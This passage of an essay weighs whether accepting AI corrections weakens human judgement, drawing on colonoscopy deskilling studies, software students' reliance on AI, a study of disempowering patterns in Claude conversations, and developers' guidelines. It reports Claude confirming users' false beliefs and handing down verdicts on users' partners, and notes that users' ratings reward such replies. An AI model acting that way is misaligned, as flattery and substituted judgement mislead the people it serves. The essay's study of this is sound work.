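The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI or to go without it, so something else may explain the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

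Even on days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than they had found unaided before the system arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload, a different mix of patients or a loss of skill would each lower the rate on days with and without AI, so this result does not show whether the doctors lost skill.

Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI during the three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked alone, which would make the problem a habit. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Romańczyk said the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less or examined patients differently. The team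 also did not test whether the fall could be reversed.

Later studies have not found the same fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not need a laboratory test.

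| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in either group. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The trial did not count tiny growths, so it could also have missed a loss confined to them. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, AI helped doctors mainly with growths under 10 mm, including many of 5 mm or less.

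Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, detection did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas stayed good. Their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) adds that studies of this question differ too much in length, patients and method to support a definite conclusion. Sánchez rates the Polish result as a "signal", a finding that suggests a hypothesis without establishing it, which seems about right given the Norwegian and Japanese results.

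When an AI marks a spot on a screen, the mark is also closer to advice than to correction, because the doctor has usually not yet decided that the spot is harmless.

### Software students who stopped judging

The software students' accounts in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, a November 2026 study, come closer to the whole argument that repeated acceptance could weaken judgement. The 43 students at the University of Victoria in Canada spent a term building web applications in teams and were encouraged to use AI. The study surveyed them three times and held focus groups with eight teams.

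Many of the students had never used the programming language the project required, and the deadlines were short. They asked AI to set up the project and got code they could not understand. When the code failed, they asked the AI to fix it, and when the fix failed, some asked a different AI. One student said that the AI seemed to know more than anyone in the team, so they saw no reason to doubt it.

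The AI kept insisting on a change to one part of another student's program, which the student thought was unnecessary. The student reconsidered each time, because the AI seemed to have "better knowledge than me", but left the code alone. Rejecting a correction can therefore take effort even for someone who holds firm, and a user who has to do it several times a day may eventually stop.

Students who kept their judgement usually had knowledge to base it on. One student gave the AI only tasks they could have done alone, and caught its mistakes. Others regained their judgement during the term. The teachers had relaxed the deadlines and added a lecture and a lab session on working with AI, and one student used the extra time to research things instead of asking AI to do them. Some students made the AI work in small steps they could test, or edited its plan before it wrote any code.

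These accounts support the third step, that people need knowledge to catch errors. They are weaker evidence that anyone lost a skill, because most of these students never had it. They failed to gain it, as did some of the learners who did worse on tests after practising with AI. The researchers also did not measure anyone's ability or count how many students had surrendered their judgement. "Surrender" was the researchers' interpretation, which they reached after the focus groups.

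The students' experience does suggest a way to lose judgement that the three-step argument leaves out. Several started the project keen to learn and ended it with no pride in the work. One said that "prompting for four months is, like, pointless". People who no longer care about the result have little reason to check it, even if they know how. Budzyń and colleagues made a similar guess about the Polish doctors, so people may lose the motivation to check before they lose the skill.

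### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Many people ask chatbots about their own lives, where a loss of judgement is harder to see than in doctors' and students' tasks, which have a right answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of such a loss in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

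They call a person disempowered if the person's beliefs are inaccurate, if their value judgements are not really their own, or if their actions go against their values. A conversation can push someone in each of these directions:

- **Reality distortion:** the AI confirms a false or unfounded belief, such as a user's suspicion that the government is following them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral verdicts to the AI, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the answer.
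- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that express their values, for example by sending a break-up message that the AI wrote.

Severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. Even so, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

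Sharma and colleagues say "potential" because they could see only what people typed in a single conversation, which seldom reveals someone's real values or what they did afterwards. They compare this potential to a doctor's power to mislead patients, who depend on the doctor's knowledge. Whether the doctor harms them depends on how the doctor uses that power.

In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, they appeared to have taken an action that went against their values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message have no reason to come back and tell Claude.

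The rates depend on another AI, Claude Opus 4.5, which graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a grade of "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe".

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average, for each of the three kinds. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Training a chatbot only to please users could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model of the kind that Anthropic uses in training and found that using it would neither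 encourage nor discourage such replies much.

These ratings are also limited because people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

The study by Sharma and colleagues is only partly about accepting corrections. In reality distortion, the most common severe kind, the AI mostly agreed with what users already believed when they needed correction. Value judgement distortion is closer to accepting corrections, because users asked questions such as "am I wrong?", accepted the AI's verdict and rarely pushed back. But the researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they cannot show that accepting many verdicts made people worse at making their own judgements.

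They also don't think deference is harmful in itself. Children defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose to follow someone else's lead. Losing a skill need not be harmful either. A sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars still knows where the ship is and can go where he likes. In their view, the loss matters only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, know their own values, or act on them. By that test, the nurse can forget long division without harm, but still needs to be able to notice when a dose is absurd.

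### Deferring on what to value

Suppose the nurse discovers that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose, which did no harm. She decides to say nothing. When she mentions this to the chatbot, it replies that she is wrong and ought to report him.

Part of this correction is factual, namely whether hospital rules require a report and whether reports prevent later accidents. She can defer on those points, as the student did on the date of a treaty. The rest concerns how much loyalty to a colleague should count against the safety of future patients, and many people think she should not defer to anyone on that.

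The main argument for deferring to an authority depends on a record that can be checked. A user can't check a chatbot's record on dilemmas about loyalty, because no reference book lists the right answers.

She also needs to understand the answer, which matters less when the question is about a date. If she reports her colleague only because the chatbot told her to, she can't explain her decision to him, and she won't know what to do next month if the mistake is smaller or the colleague is a frightened trainee.

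The right answer to some questions also depends on who is asking. Whether someone should leave a secure job for a risky one depends partly on what they care about, just as the meaning of the writer's odd phrase depended on what he wanted to say. Sharma and colleagues go further and treat values in general as something people have to discover for themselves. In their view, an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own values for theirs, however good its intentions.

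That seems too strong for some cases. If a man thinks he is entitled to read his girlfriend's messages, a chatbot that talks him out of it has helped him. Sharma and colleagues could reply that by "values" they mean a person's deeper principles, and that reading her messages may already violate his. But this will not be true of everyone, and most people learned their principles partly by being corrected by parents and friends.

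Moral deference can also be sensible when someone has reason to distrust their own judgement. If the colleague is the nurse's best friend, she should suspect that the friendship is affecting her view, and an outsider's opinion is evidence that it is. She can take the chatbot's reply as a reason to think again without accepting it as final.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies in which participants could revise their judgements about everyday moral dilemmas after hearing from an AI. In the first, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than the AI, but the AI persuaded them just as much. In the second, participants talked to a real language model, and neither its past performance nor how trustworthy they found it affected how much it persuaded them.

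In the third, the AI defended its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, and absurd ones may have made the AI less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI one reply at a time, if the advice "seems good enough". This worries them because being convinced by reasons can help a person grow morally, while deferring can prevent that growth.

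The result is good evidence that something other than the AI's stated reasons changed people's minds, but it is less clear that this was deference. Most people can think of reasons on both sides of an everyday dilemma, so a recommendation without reasons may prompt them to reconsider and reach a new view by themselves. Doing so would be harder on the tricky reasoning questions that Jones and colleagues used, which may be why a full conversation persuaded their participants much more often than a single line did.

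### Errors that everyone shares

A person who keeps accepting an AI's corrections risks weakening only their own judgement, but if millions of people accept corrections from the same model, they also start to make the same mistakes.

Suppose 101 nurses each answer a question about a drug, and each has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right more than 99.99% of the time. Now suppose they all adopt the answer of one chatbot that is right 90% of the time. Each nurse is now right more often, but the majority is wrong 10% of the time, because whenever the chatbot is wrong, all 101 nurses are too.

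The example exaggerates the loss, because people's errors are never fully independent. Nurses who trained with the same textbook share its mistakes, and hospitals do not settle doses by vote. But disagreement is still useful, because people can see from it that something needs checking. If the chatbot has the wrong limit for one drug, a nurse who doubts it may ask a colleague who got the same wrong figure from the same chatbot. Lange's rule that users should hesitate when a comparable authority disagrees does not help if nobody disagrees. Asking a second company's model may not help either. All five models, for example, gave the same wrong answer about a European Union regulation.

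In conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude described users' partners and relatives as "toxic" or "narcissistic". A harsh friend who talks like this influences a few people, but a popular model whose verdicts many users accept could change what a whole society regards as a normal quarrel.

One advantage of shared errors is that a company can correct them for everyone at once, whereas an error in a textbook stays in printed copies for years. But someone who is still in the habit of checking has to find the error first.

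### Whether the lost skill still matters

Some people think these worries are overblown, since everyone already depends on experts. The student has never read a seventeenth-century treaty, and most patients could not check a prescription. Nobody thinks relying on experts has ruined their judgement, and it leaves them free to become good at something else.

Relying on other people's expertise works because someone still has the skill. Patients can safely know little about drugs if pharmacists know a lot, but if pharmacists also accept whatever a chatbot tells them, patients are depending on people who no longer check. Ordinary users may therefore lose little by deferring to AI outside their own field, but experts have more to lose by deferring within theirs. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians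 feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

A skill may also become obsolete. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, that the big question about deskilling is whether it matters. He pointed out that many doctors would struggle to examine a heart without a stethoscope, as doctors did in the eighteenth century, and that nobody minds. Omer Ahmad, a specialist in London who published an editorial alongside the Polish study, answers that AI is different because it needs people to supervise it for years. Developers train a system at one point in time, and it may unintentionally get worse as the world changes.

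Ahmad's point shows why some people must keep the skill, but not why everyone must. A hospital could have a few doctors regularly work without AI and compare their results with the system's. Airlines already give pilots special training to maintain skills that would otherwise fade through reliance on autopilot. The information scientist Kevin Crowston told Lenharo that he hopes people will think about which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to hand over.

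A third reply is that people who accept corrections from a more accurate source end up with more accurate beliefs. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic problems, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access would have done better on those problems if they had deferred to it more.

In the earlier worked example, an ordinary user reached 84.5% accuracy by accepting every correction. Suppose years of acceptance leave her as error-prone as the beginner, who is wrong half the time. With the same AI, her accuracy would fall to 77.5%. A better AI could bring her back to 84.5%, but it would have to correct 74% of her wrong answers instead of 60%.

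Models have improved so fast that many will pass that mark on ordinary subjects. As they improve, a user could lose a lot of skill and still produce better work each year. She would notice the loss only when the AI made a mistake she once would have caught, or when it was unavailable and her accuracy was 50% instead of 70%.

### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution it published for its AI model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can simply write it. If the person has said they want to improve, Claude should help them do that instead. Anthropic also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking, offer balanced perspectives, and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people at once.

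In its constitution, Anthropic compares depending on AI to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is healthy if the source is reliable and people would trust it less if it were not. When participants in Jones and colleagues' study got no feedback, they followed good and bad advisers about equally, so they did not meet the second condition.

In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to help users make their own best decisions and forbids them to steer users towards any agenda of their own. In 2025 the company added guidance against encouraging emotional reliance on the assistant or isolation.

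Such guidelines are hard to apply to a single correction. The job applicant may want to write better English, or he may just want the job, and a chatbot cannot tell which from his request to check the letter. Asking him what he meant by every odd phrase would protect his judgement, but he might switch to a chatbot that asks fewer questions. The chatbot could instead correct "informations" without comment and ask only what he meant by the phrase about sleeves.

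The guidelines also describe how companies want their models to behave, which is not always how they do behave. Sharma and colleagues found Claude judging users' partners when it could have helped the users work out what they valued. Anthropic describes these users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude as going along with it. The company acknowledges that its safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time, so they may miss dependence that grows over months.
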